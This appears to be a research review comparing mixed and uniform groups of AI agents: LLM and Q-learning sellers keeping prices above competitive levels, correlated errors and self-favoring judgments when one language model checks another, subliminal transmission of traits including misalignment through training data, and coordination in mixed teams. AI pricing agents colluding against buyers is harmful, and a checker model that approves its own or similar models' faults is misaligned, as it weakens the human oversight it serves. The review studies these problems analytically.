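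Lee's experiment shows that an average of uniform markets can poorly predict a mixed one, and that a single model can strongly influence the price. The ranking of the four vendors will probably not carry over to their stronger models. GPT-5-nano drifted above the monopoly price without calculating its profit, whereas the full GPT-5 reached an index of 0.56 in Lee and Park's two-seller markets. Stronger models still seem able to keep prices high. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, it priced above the Nash level, and their main result also held when the two firms used different pricing agents.

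The size of Lee's mixing effects may not carry over either, because the largest price drops all involve GPT-5-nano. A model that calculates what it earns at each price should not stay at one where most buyers leave. Claude with DeepSeek is the only pairing in which neither model had any overpriced or below-cost runs in its uniform markets, so it may be the best guide to sellers that avoid such mistakes. The mixing effect for this pairing was −0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.03, and the pairing's price was only 0.05 above that of four DeepSeek sellers.

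## Markets and laboratories where only some sellers use algorithms

Outside simulations, sellers that use pricing software often compete with people who set prices by hand. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, cites a 2016 estimate that only a third of the sellers of Amazon's most popular products used a pricing algorithm. These markets are also mixed groups, and economists have studied them in the field and in the laboratory.

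### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to follow about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018, while pricing software that learns from data was spreading through the industry. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behavior. For each station, they found the week in which each of three measures shifted most: how often the station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other.

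This method identified 3,323 adopters, over half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. A trade magazine reported that one vendor's software became available in Germany that summer, which fits this timing, but the vendor told the researchers it had never been active there. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe a later version of the study that also looks at how stations respond to oil prices and local weather. This version classifies about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

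Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas and to face more competitors, so comparing their margins directly with those of other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand. A station is more likely to adopt if many of those stations have done so, and a head office is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at one station. This approach isolates the effect of the software only if adopting brands did not change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

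Adoption did not clearly change the average margin of stations with no competitor in their postcode. The most informative results come from nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, where the margin without software was about 8.4 cents per litre. When both stations adopted, the margin rose by 3.2 cents, or 38 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 5.6 cents). When only one adopted, the estimated change was −0.8 cents (−2.4 to +0.8). In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for markets of two and three stations, where margins rise only if every station adopts.

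The two-station estimates imply a mixing effect of about −2.4 cents per litre, or −1.6 cents if a single adopter has no effect. But the mixed markets were not clearly cheaper than those without the software, so one station failing to coordinate is enough to explain the result.

The study suggests that similarity matters but cannot prove it, because nobody knows which software the stations used. Two rivals that both adopted pricing software may have bought the same program or programs from different vendors. If most used different vendors, the study would be evidence that variety among algorithms does not protect buyers. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to settle this.

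After both stations adopted algorithms, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. This gradual rise fits programs slowly learning to coordinate. If they had failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high from the start. Each station also became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. These cuts may be punishment or ordinary price-matching. Only about 100 of the markets ever had two adopters, so the later estimates rest on little data.

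### Unequal speed online

Online retailers differ widely in how often they change prices. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices from five large US retailers, and their online appendix lists more than 3.5 million observations for seven brands of allergy medicine. Some retailers updated prices weekly, others daily or within the hour. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown report that the faster retailers reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less than those rivals.

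This fits their model of unequal pricing speed. But the data include no comparable market in which all retailers update equally often, so the claim that unequal speed raises everyone's prices still depends on the model. Faster retailers might also charge less because their costs are lower.

Assad and colleagues tested the model on petrol stations. If unequal technology softens competition, a station without software should earn more once its rival adopts it. The margins of such stations did not change significantly, and they conclude that the model does not seem to apply there. But this is a weak test of unequal speed, because stations whose response time changed sharply only went from 64 minutes to 54. That difference is tiny compared with the gap between a retailer that updates prices weekly and one that does so hourly.

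Germany has since made the timing of price rises more uniform. In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, the economics ministry proposed limiting how often stations could raise their prices (Siemroth, 2026). Under the resulting rule, seven or eight price spikes a day became a single rise at midday. DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, and the research institute ZEW compared about 15,000 stations over two weeks before and after the change and found that profit margins rose significantly. This is consistent with Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations of simultaneous updating, but a simpler explanation is that stations have reason to raise their prices further when they can do so only once a day.

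### One algorithm among human sellers

In a laboratory, the researcher decides which sellers get an algorithm and knows exactly how it works. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) put 309 participants into three-seller markets with only two prices, high and low. Each seller earns 800 points if all three charge the high price and 480 if all charge the low one. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 1,440 and the others earn nothing.

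In some markets, an algorithm set one seller's price, and a passive participant received that seller's profit. The algorithm charged the high price in the first round. In each later round, its chance of charging the high price equaled the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round.

When participants knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of an algorithm in their market, sellers charged the high price 34 percent of the time in markets with an algorithm and 19 percent in markets without one. When participants knew for certain whether their market had one, the figures were 28 percent with an algorithm and 26 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The algorithm can raise prices because it returns to the high price more often than people do. After a round in which one rival priced high and the other low, it prices high half the time, compared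 with 26 percent for human sellers. As a result, its owner earned significantly less than the two rivals, much like the Gemini sellers in Lee's mixed markets.

Mixing lowered prices, however, relative to the right baseline, which is the weighted average of the uniform groups. Three copies of this algorithm would charge the high price in every round, so that average is 46 percent when participants were uncertain and 51 percent when they knew. The mixing effects are therefore −12 and −23 percentage points.

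Werner trained Q-learners against each other, selected one that was profitable and hard to exploit, and froze the pricing rule it had learned. In his market, sellers offer identical products at whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and each of 60 buyers will pay up to 4. He uses 1 as the Nash price, and the monopoly price is 4. The algorithm charges 4 if, in the last round, all sellers charged 4 or all sellers charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. The experiment had 313 participants, some of whom only received the algorithm's profits.

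| Sellers | Average price | Weighted average of uniform groups | Mixing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | | |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 | 3.23 | −0.62 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 | | |
| Three people | 1.86 | | |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 | 1.99 | −0.67 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 | 2.13 | +0.35 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 | | |

The positive effect in the table depends on the choice of baseline. Werner's figure for three algorithms is an average over 1,000 training runs, many of which ended at low prices. Three copies of the algorithm that people faced would charge 4. Using that price as the baseline changes the effect for one person and two algorithms from +0.35 to −0.81.

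In markets with two sellers, replacing one person with the algorithm made no significant difference, as in the German data. In markets with three, it lowered the average price from 1.86 to 1.32, the opposite of what Normann and Sternberg found. The evidence for this drop is weak (p = 0.07, with seven independent groups on each side), but the algorithm's rule would explain it well. Once anyone has undercut, the algorithm charges 1 until all three sellers charge 1 in the same round. It then returns to 4, and both people have to join it at once. Most pairs of people never did this and stayed at 1. Normann and Sternberg's algorithm needs only one cooperative rival to start raising its price again.

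People who faced only algorithms did better. With one algorithm, an estimated 61 percent of participants kept charging 4. Another 29 percent undercut the algorithm by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round to reset it, and then undercut it again. In a market of two, this cycle earns an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from charging 4 throughout. Against two algorithms, the cycle earns 100, more than the 80 from charging 4, so the algorithms' rule, which resists exploitation in a market of two, becomes exploitable with three sellers.

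### When people can choose the algorithm

Firms choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) adds this choice to Werner's two-seller market and uses the same algorithm. The experiment assigned 100 participants to each of three versions, and everyone played five matches, each a series of rounds against the same rival. In the first version, people set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand over pricing to the algorithm for a whole match. In the third, they could ask the algorithm for recommendations and override them.

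| Option available | Price in first match | Price in fifth match | Price over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

By the fifth match, prices were significantly lower in both versions with an algorithm than in the version without one. But full delegation raised prices in the first match, and its average price over all rounds was not significantly different from the average with no algorithm. Normann and colleagues' summary that prices were lower in both versions is therefore too strong for full delegation.

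Full delegation failed to keep prices up mainly because often only one of the two sellers in a market delegated. After the first match, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of markets, and one did in around half. When both delegated, they earned 120 each per round. When only one did, it earned 57 and its rival 95, and when neither did, they earned 50 each. Delegating therefore earned a seller more on average whatever its rival did, yet fewer people chose it as the experiment went on.

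Many sellers who delegated to the algorithm had seen a rival take advantage of them. In 44 of 127 mixed markets, the human seller used the cycle of undercutting and resetting, and the delegating seller earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. The cycle also lowers the undercutter's own earnings. The participants had practiced against the algorithm and knew that cooperating with it paid best, so Normann and colleagues think many of them cared more about beating their rival than about their own earnings.

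Recommendations failed for a different reason. Both sellers accepted the algorithm's help in 62 to 72 percent of markets, but they often ignored its advice. When it recommended a price of 1 to end a punishment, people charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases. They may have meant to restore cooperation, but the algorithm kept recommending 1 until both sellers charged that price.

### What a human partner can tell us

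The petrol study covers real firms over three years. It can show that margins rose when software spread through a whole local market, but it cannot separate the effect of the programs' similarity from that of their capability. The laboratory studies can identify the effect of adding a particular algorithm because the researchers assigned it. Delegation is an exception, since participants determined their own market type by choosing whether to use an algorithm. Even in markets where nobody delegated, people who had declined an algorithm set lower prices than people who were never offered one.

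None of these experiments pairs two different algorithms, and a person is an unusual substitute for a second one. A person may give up money just to beat a rival, which a profit-maximizing program would not do. People also get better at colluding quickly. Werner's groups of three people raised their average price from 1.57 in the first match to 2.40 in the third, by which point they colluded as well as three Q-learners. An algorithm with a rigid rule for restoring cooperation does badly with partners that have not learned the rule, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other AI systems. Eschenbaum and colleagues' frozen Q-learners had similar trouble with each other.

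### Shared pricing software and the law

Competing firms that buy pricing software from the same vendor are the clearest real case of low variety. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners. According to Clark and Ershov, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let owners coordinate on higher rents. Another suit accused Las Vegas hotel operators of doing the same with a program called Rainmaker.

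A shared vendor can affect prices by pooling its clients' private data and by applying the same method to all of them. Lawyers call it hub-and-spoke collusion when the vendor coordinates its clients. Assad and colleagues cite a study by Decarolis and Rovigatti in which online advertisers that shared a bidding agency paid the platform less. This suggests that a common intermediary can weaken competition, but it does not separate the effect of pooled data from that of a shared method.

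The legal response has focused on data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate a rent, and any nonpublic data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that align prices between competing users. Competing landlords could still use the same software.

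California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms", defined as methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. Using the same software is therefore not enough by itself to violate the law. A violation also requires either an agreement to restrain trade or coercion to adopt a recommended price. New York's 2025 law covers only rental housing. It prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from two or more owners and recommends what to charge.

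The focus on data has some experimental support, since hiding a rival's prices lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' study. But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners coordinated using only posted prices and their own profits, so a ban on pooling private data would not have stopped them. California's law would not have stopped them either, because there was no agreement or coercion.

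## Measurements of whether different model families check each other independently

Companies that use one language model to check another's work also have to choose between similar and different models. A checker from a different model family may not share the first model's blind spots, so it could catch faults that the first model would overlook in its own work. It may also be less prone to favoritism, the tendency to approve answers that resemble its own.

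The pricing experiments don't bear on blind spots, and they bear on favoritism only by analogy. A checker that lets a fault pass and a seller that declines to undercut a rival both go easy on another agent, but their incentives are very different. Sellers earn more by keeping prices high, and they meet the same rivals repeatedly. A checker usually gains nothing by approving a bad answer, doesn't depend on how the other model responds, and may judge that answer only once, without knowing who wrote it. Misread signals can break up coordination between sellers, but they would not make a lenient checker stricter. Lee's finding that mixing vendors lowered prices is therefore little reason to expect better checking. The analogy would be closer if two models reviewed each other repeatedly and each was rewarded for the other's approval, but none of the experiments described below works that way.

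### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same work, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all faults, the share that gets through is

both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √[ m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) ]

Here ρ is the error correlation, which is 0 if the checkers' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The correlations in this table are illustrative.

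| Pair of checkers | First misses | Second misses | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Same model | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 16.8% |
| Mixed, equally good | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Mixed, second one weaker | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 17.8% |

In this example, switching to an equally good checker from another family stops more than a quarter of the faults that would have slipped through. The switch breaks even if the new checker misses 36 percent of faults, and the benefit is gone at 40 percent. A company could therefore accept a noticeably weaker checker for the sake of variety, but not one that misses twice as many faults.

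### Models from different developers often fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest study of shared mistakes. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random picks would agree 33 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 percent for the models and 13 percent for random picks.

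On HELM, accuracy predicted shared errors better than having the same developer did. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, and only 2 points more often if they had the same developer. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7, and a shared base architecture another 8. Choosing models from different developers therefore reduced shared errors more among the open models on Hugging Face than among the mostly larger commercial models on HELM.

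The 60 percent figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, not how often that happens, so it is not an error correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured error correlation for much newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At 92 percent accuracy, when one model was wrong, a second was also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

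On this test, leading models from different developers were no less correlated than models from the same developer, with an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Copies of a single model would probably be more alike than the three Gemini models, which differ from each other. Two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.24 on average between different small models.

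Other tests do find a benefit. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that validate product labels for online shops, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, but pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so it matters a great deal which models are paired. The nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

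The table puts these correlations into the two-checker formula, assuming that each checker misses 20 percent.

| Judges | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE, same family | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| SynthAVE, different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, Gemini models | 0.40 | 10.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different developers | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 10.3% |

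With the SynthAVE correlations, a checker from another family does worse than one from the same family if it misses more than about 31 percent of faults. This threshold is lower than the one in the illustrative example.

The lowest error correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, 0.07, was between leading models and small open ones. Mixing them would reduce shared errors only slightly, because the small models were right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the leading ones. By the two-checker formula, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8 percent of pairs, compared with about 5.3 percent for two leading models from different developers. The leading model and the small one would also disagree on about 35 percent of pairs, compared with 11 percent for the two leading models. A company that had people settle the disagreements would pay for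 about three times as many reviews to avoid one shared error per 200 pairs.

### Some of the shared errors may be the benchmark's

A faulty answer key makes accurate models' errors look correlated. Suppose two judges err independently, each on 5 percent of items, and the key is wrong on 4 percent. When the key is wrong, both judges usually answer correctly and get marked wrong. Their measured error correlation would be about 0.40 instead of zero.

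Hossain and colleagues tested whether wrong labels inflate the correlation by flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used ten judges built from small open models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. Wrong labels matter most for judges that are right more than 90 percent of the time. They could also inflate Kim and colleagues' 60 percent figure, since two models that correctly answer a question with a faulty key are counted as agreeing on a wrong answer. The finding that better models share more errors may therefore be partly an artifact of wrong labels, though we don't know how much.

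Ambiguous grading rules can have the same effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized models built to make grading decisions and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialized model. The study lists unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, along with shared training and overly literal reading.

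The figure for forecasting is even higher but harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average error correlation across the three vendors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

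Spiro defines a forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All forecasters share the outcome, and this alone makes their errors correlate. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers, centered on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not show that the three models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research instead of calculating it for people who answered the same questions.

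The better evidence of a common bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so asking a second vendor's model would not have corrected the error.

### Which kinds of difference predict separate failures

If the developer's name is an unreliable guide, a company needs another way to find a checker with different blind spots. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested two possible guides on 38 models: differences in the meaning of the models' answers and differences in how the text is put together.

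Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured the second kind of difference with a file-compression program. These programs store repeated patterns only once, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They repeated the measurement with the characters in each answer shuffled and removed the part of the result that the shuffled text accounted for. The remainder reflects the order of the characters, not just how often each model uses them.

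They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce given the models' accuracy and the appeal of the wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess fell from 0.167 for the pairs most similar in text order to 0.086 for the least similar. It hardly changed with similarity in meaning, going from 0.141 for the most similar pairs to 0.139 for the least similar. Two models that express different ideas in open-ended answers may therefore still fail on the same questions.

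The method needs only the models' ordinary output, so a buyer could apply it to commercial models. However, text-order distance is only weakly related to shared failure. The rank correlation between them was −0.22 after controlling for the models' capability and for differences in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou did not test whether picking a more distant checker catches more faults.

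### Do judges favor similar models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for favoritism by comparing the scores that judges give with how similar the judged models are to them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will be right or wrong together on 82 percent of questions. The researchers therefore used

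similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones would be.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model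 marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent right against 41 percent for the small Qwen model.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce the same scores. A judge will mark a wrong answer right if it would give that answer itself, and a similar model is more likely to have given it. Kim and colleagues' results show that this can happen. They simulated judges by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own, so a preference for similar models could not affect the scores. These judges still overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

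*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, comes closer to separating the two. It looked only at wrong answers, hid which model had written them, and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. General leniency cannot explain that result, but a model that misreads an image once may misread it again when it checks the answer.

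A company choosing a checker would need different remedies for favoritism and shared blind spots. Hiding which model wrote an answer, or rewriting the answer in a neutral style, might reduce favoritism, but a checker with the same blind spot as the writer would still approve the mistake.

Checking seems to be less valuable when the models are similar. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine kinds of problem, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For example, if a model solves 60 percent of problems and 75 percent of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself.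 Among pairs from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of checkers from other families. A strong model can gain little from checking itself because most of its answers are already right, while the models it checks in other families are often weaker and have more errors to correct. Their mistakes may also be easier to spot. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from checking themselves, had already reconsidered their answers while solving the problem in 96 and 73 percent of cases, respectively, so a further check by the same model would add little even if it did not favor its own answers.

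### A test with planted errors

Planting errors avoids some of the problems with answer keys, because the researcher knows that each error is real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each. A new session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors in its first round of reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, or 56.7 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for two rounds by Claude.

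Most of this 14-point advantage probably comes from having a better second reviewer. Claude's three rounds matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, so its second review was much weaker than GPT-5.4's, which matched 64. If GPT-5.4 had matched just as many errors, but its misses had been as correlated with Claude's as those of another Claude review, the pair would have reached roughly 53 to 56 percent. Missing different errors therefore accounts for at most about 4 of the 14 points. In Song's own comparison, the mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by a similar 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

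Even that may be too generous. A program counted the matches by comparing each review with Korean descriptions of the errors. Two-thirds of Claude's first-round reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song also could not check the Claude records against the model's original output.

Claude showed no sign of reviewing its own code leniently. On a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, Claude scored 41 percent on code and GPT-5.4 scored 37 percent. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42 percent and Claude 25 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found fewer errors than Claude, so being from a different family did not make up for being a weaker model.

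Song also attributed about 9 percent of outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. Usually, the reviewer had claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. One drawback of a mixed pair is that people have to spend time dismissing such reports.

A company can also make a checker more independent without switching to another model family. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a model can catch its own errors by comparing several attempts at the same task, focusing on particular claims, or looking up evidence that the attempts left out. These methods don't remove blind spots from training, but a source that contradicts the answer may expose them.

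### Traits that pass between models with a shared base

A checker can lose its independence after a company has chosen it, if the developer trains it on text written by the model it is supposed to check. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such training can pass on traits even when the text looks harmless. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way.

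In their 2025 summary, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model transmits behavioural traits to a student through hidden signals in data only when the two share a base model. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple and that the mechanism is still unclear.

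Later studies confirm the effect but differ on how robust it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced it in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but found essentially none in Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that adds a small set of parameters instead of changing the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training.

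Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute both the LoRA explanation and the need for a shared base. They passed a preference on to a small model while training all of its parameters. They also paired teachers and students that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and counted the runs in which the student favored the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group.

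| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

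A shared base is therefore not necessary, but transmission is much weaker without one. A few runs between unlike models did show large increases, up to 61 percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. The smaller typical effects may explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which tested only three traits, found no transmission between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in commercial models.

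Choosing a checker with a different base model should still reduce the risk, at least when the training data consist of numbers. It may help less when the data are ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites research in which a trait passed between different architectures through natural language, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Developers who train a checker on another model's reports or conversations would be using this kind of text.

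## Comparisons of mixed and uniform teams on shared tasks

If unlike agents find it harder to keep prices high together, they may also find it harder to cooperate when people want them to. Lee's results give this some support, because sellers in some of the mixed markets earned less than they would have under competition. In a team with a shared goal, nobody benefits when the members fail to coordinate. Mixing can harm such a team in four ways, some of which researchers have measured much better than others.

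| Cost of mixing | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A weaker member lowers the team's average ability | Measured repeatedly, and often large |
| Members misread each other because they follow different conventions | Measured in games and puzzles: very large for agents trained from scratch, usually smaller for language models |
| One member loses out by cooperating with another that does not | Mostly argued from the payoffs of games, with a little indirect measurement |
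| The team is more expensive to run and test | Running costs measured, testing costs mostly estimated |

### Why separately trained agents fail together

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to explain why agents that work well together can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two agents each pick one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. A match on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and a match on the tenth earns 0.9.

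A pair trained together in self-play soon settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point and scores 1 every time, but which lever it settles on depends on chance during training. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, the two agents pick the same lever one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. They would score far higher with the 0.9-point lever, the only one that both can single out, but self-play never leads to it because it is worth less.

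Other-Play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, shuffles the labels of interchangeable options separately for each agent. An agent can't learn to rely on the third lever if its partner's third lever is a different one, so it learns to choose the 0.9 lever.

They also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The colors are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The table gives average scores for agents all built on the same learning algorithm.

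| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Standard agents lost almost all of their score when paired with a new partner. In one pair, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The extra task of predicting whether a card is playable helped more than Other-Play did by itself. Together, the two remedies removed about nine-tenths of the loss without lowering self-play scores. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an agent trained with both remedies than with a self-play agent (15.75 against 9.15).

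Eschenbaum and colleagues matched frozen Q-learning sellers with new rivals, and the sellers failed in much the same way. Other-Play would not directly help them collude because prices, unlike card colors, are not interchangeable.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be very hard to compute. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided this requirement by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive cross-play scores by training all the agents at once.

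Companies would also write their own versions of such a method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of Other-Play for the game Yokai, varying details such as the neural network, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. They kept the 11 that played well enough with their training partners. Separately trained agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within what chance could produce. Mixing versions therefore added no visible loss beyond the one caused by separate training, at least when everyone agrees on the method.

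### Language models bring some shared conventions

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, so they don't have to invent every convention during training. In Hanabi, mixed teams of these models show no sign of the collapse that Hu and colleagues found. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of o4-mini with one Grok 3 Mini scored between the two, although the evidence is preliminary.

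Copies do have an advantage when the players cannot communicate at all. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions in which the only goal is to pick what the others pick. They measured success as the chance that two randomly chosen players match:

coordination index = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of players and m_j is the number that chose option j. Suppose two families of five players each have different favorite options, and every player picks their family's favorite. The index is 1 within each family but 0.44 for all ten players together.

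Aharon and colleagues found that groups of models from a single family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not improve coordination. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item in a randomly ordered list.

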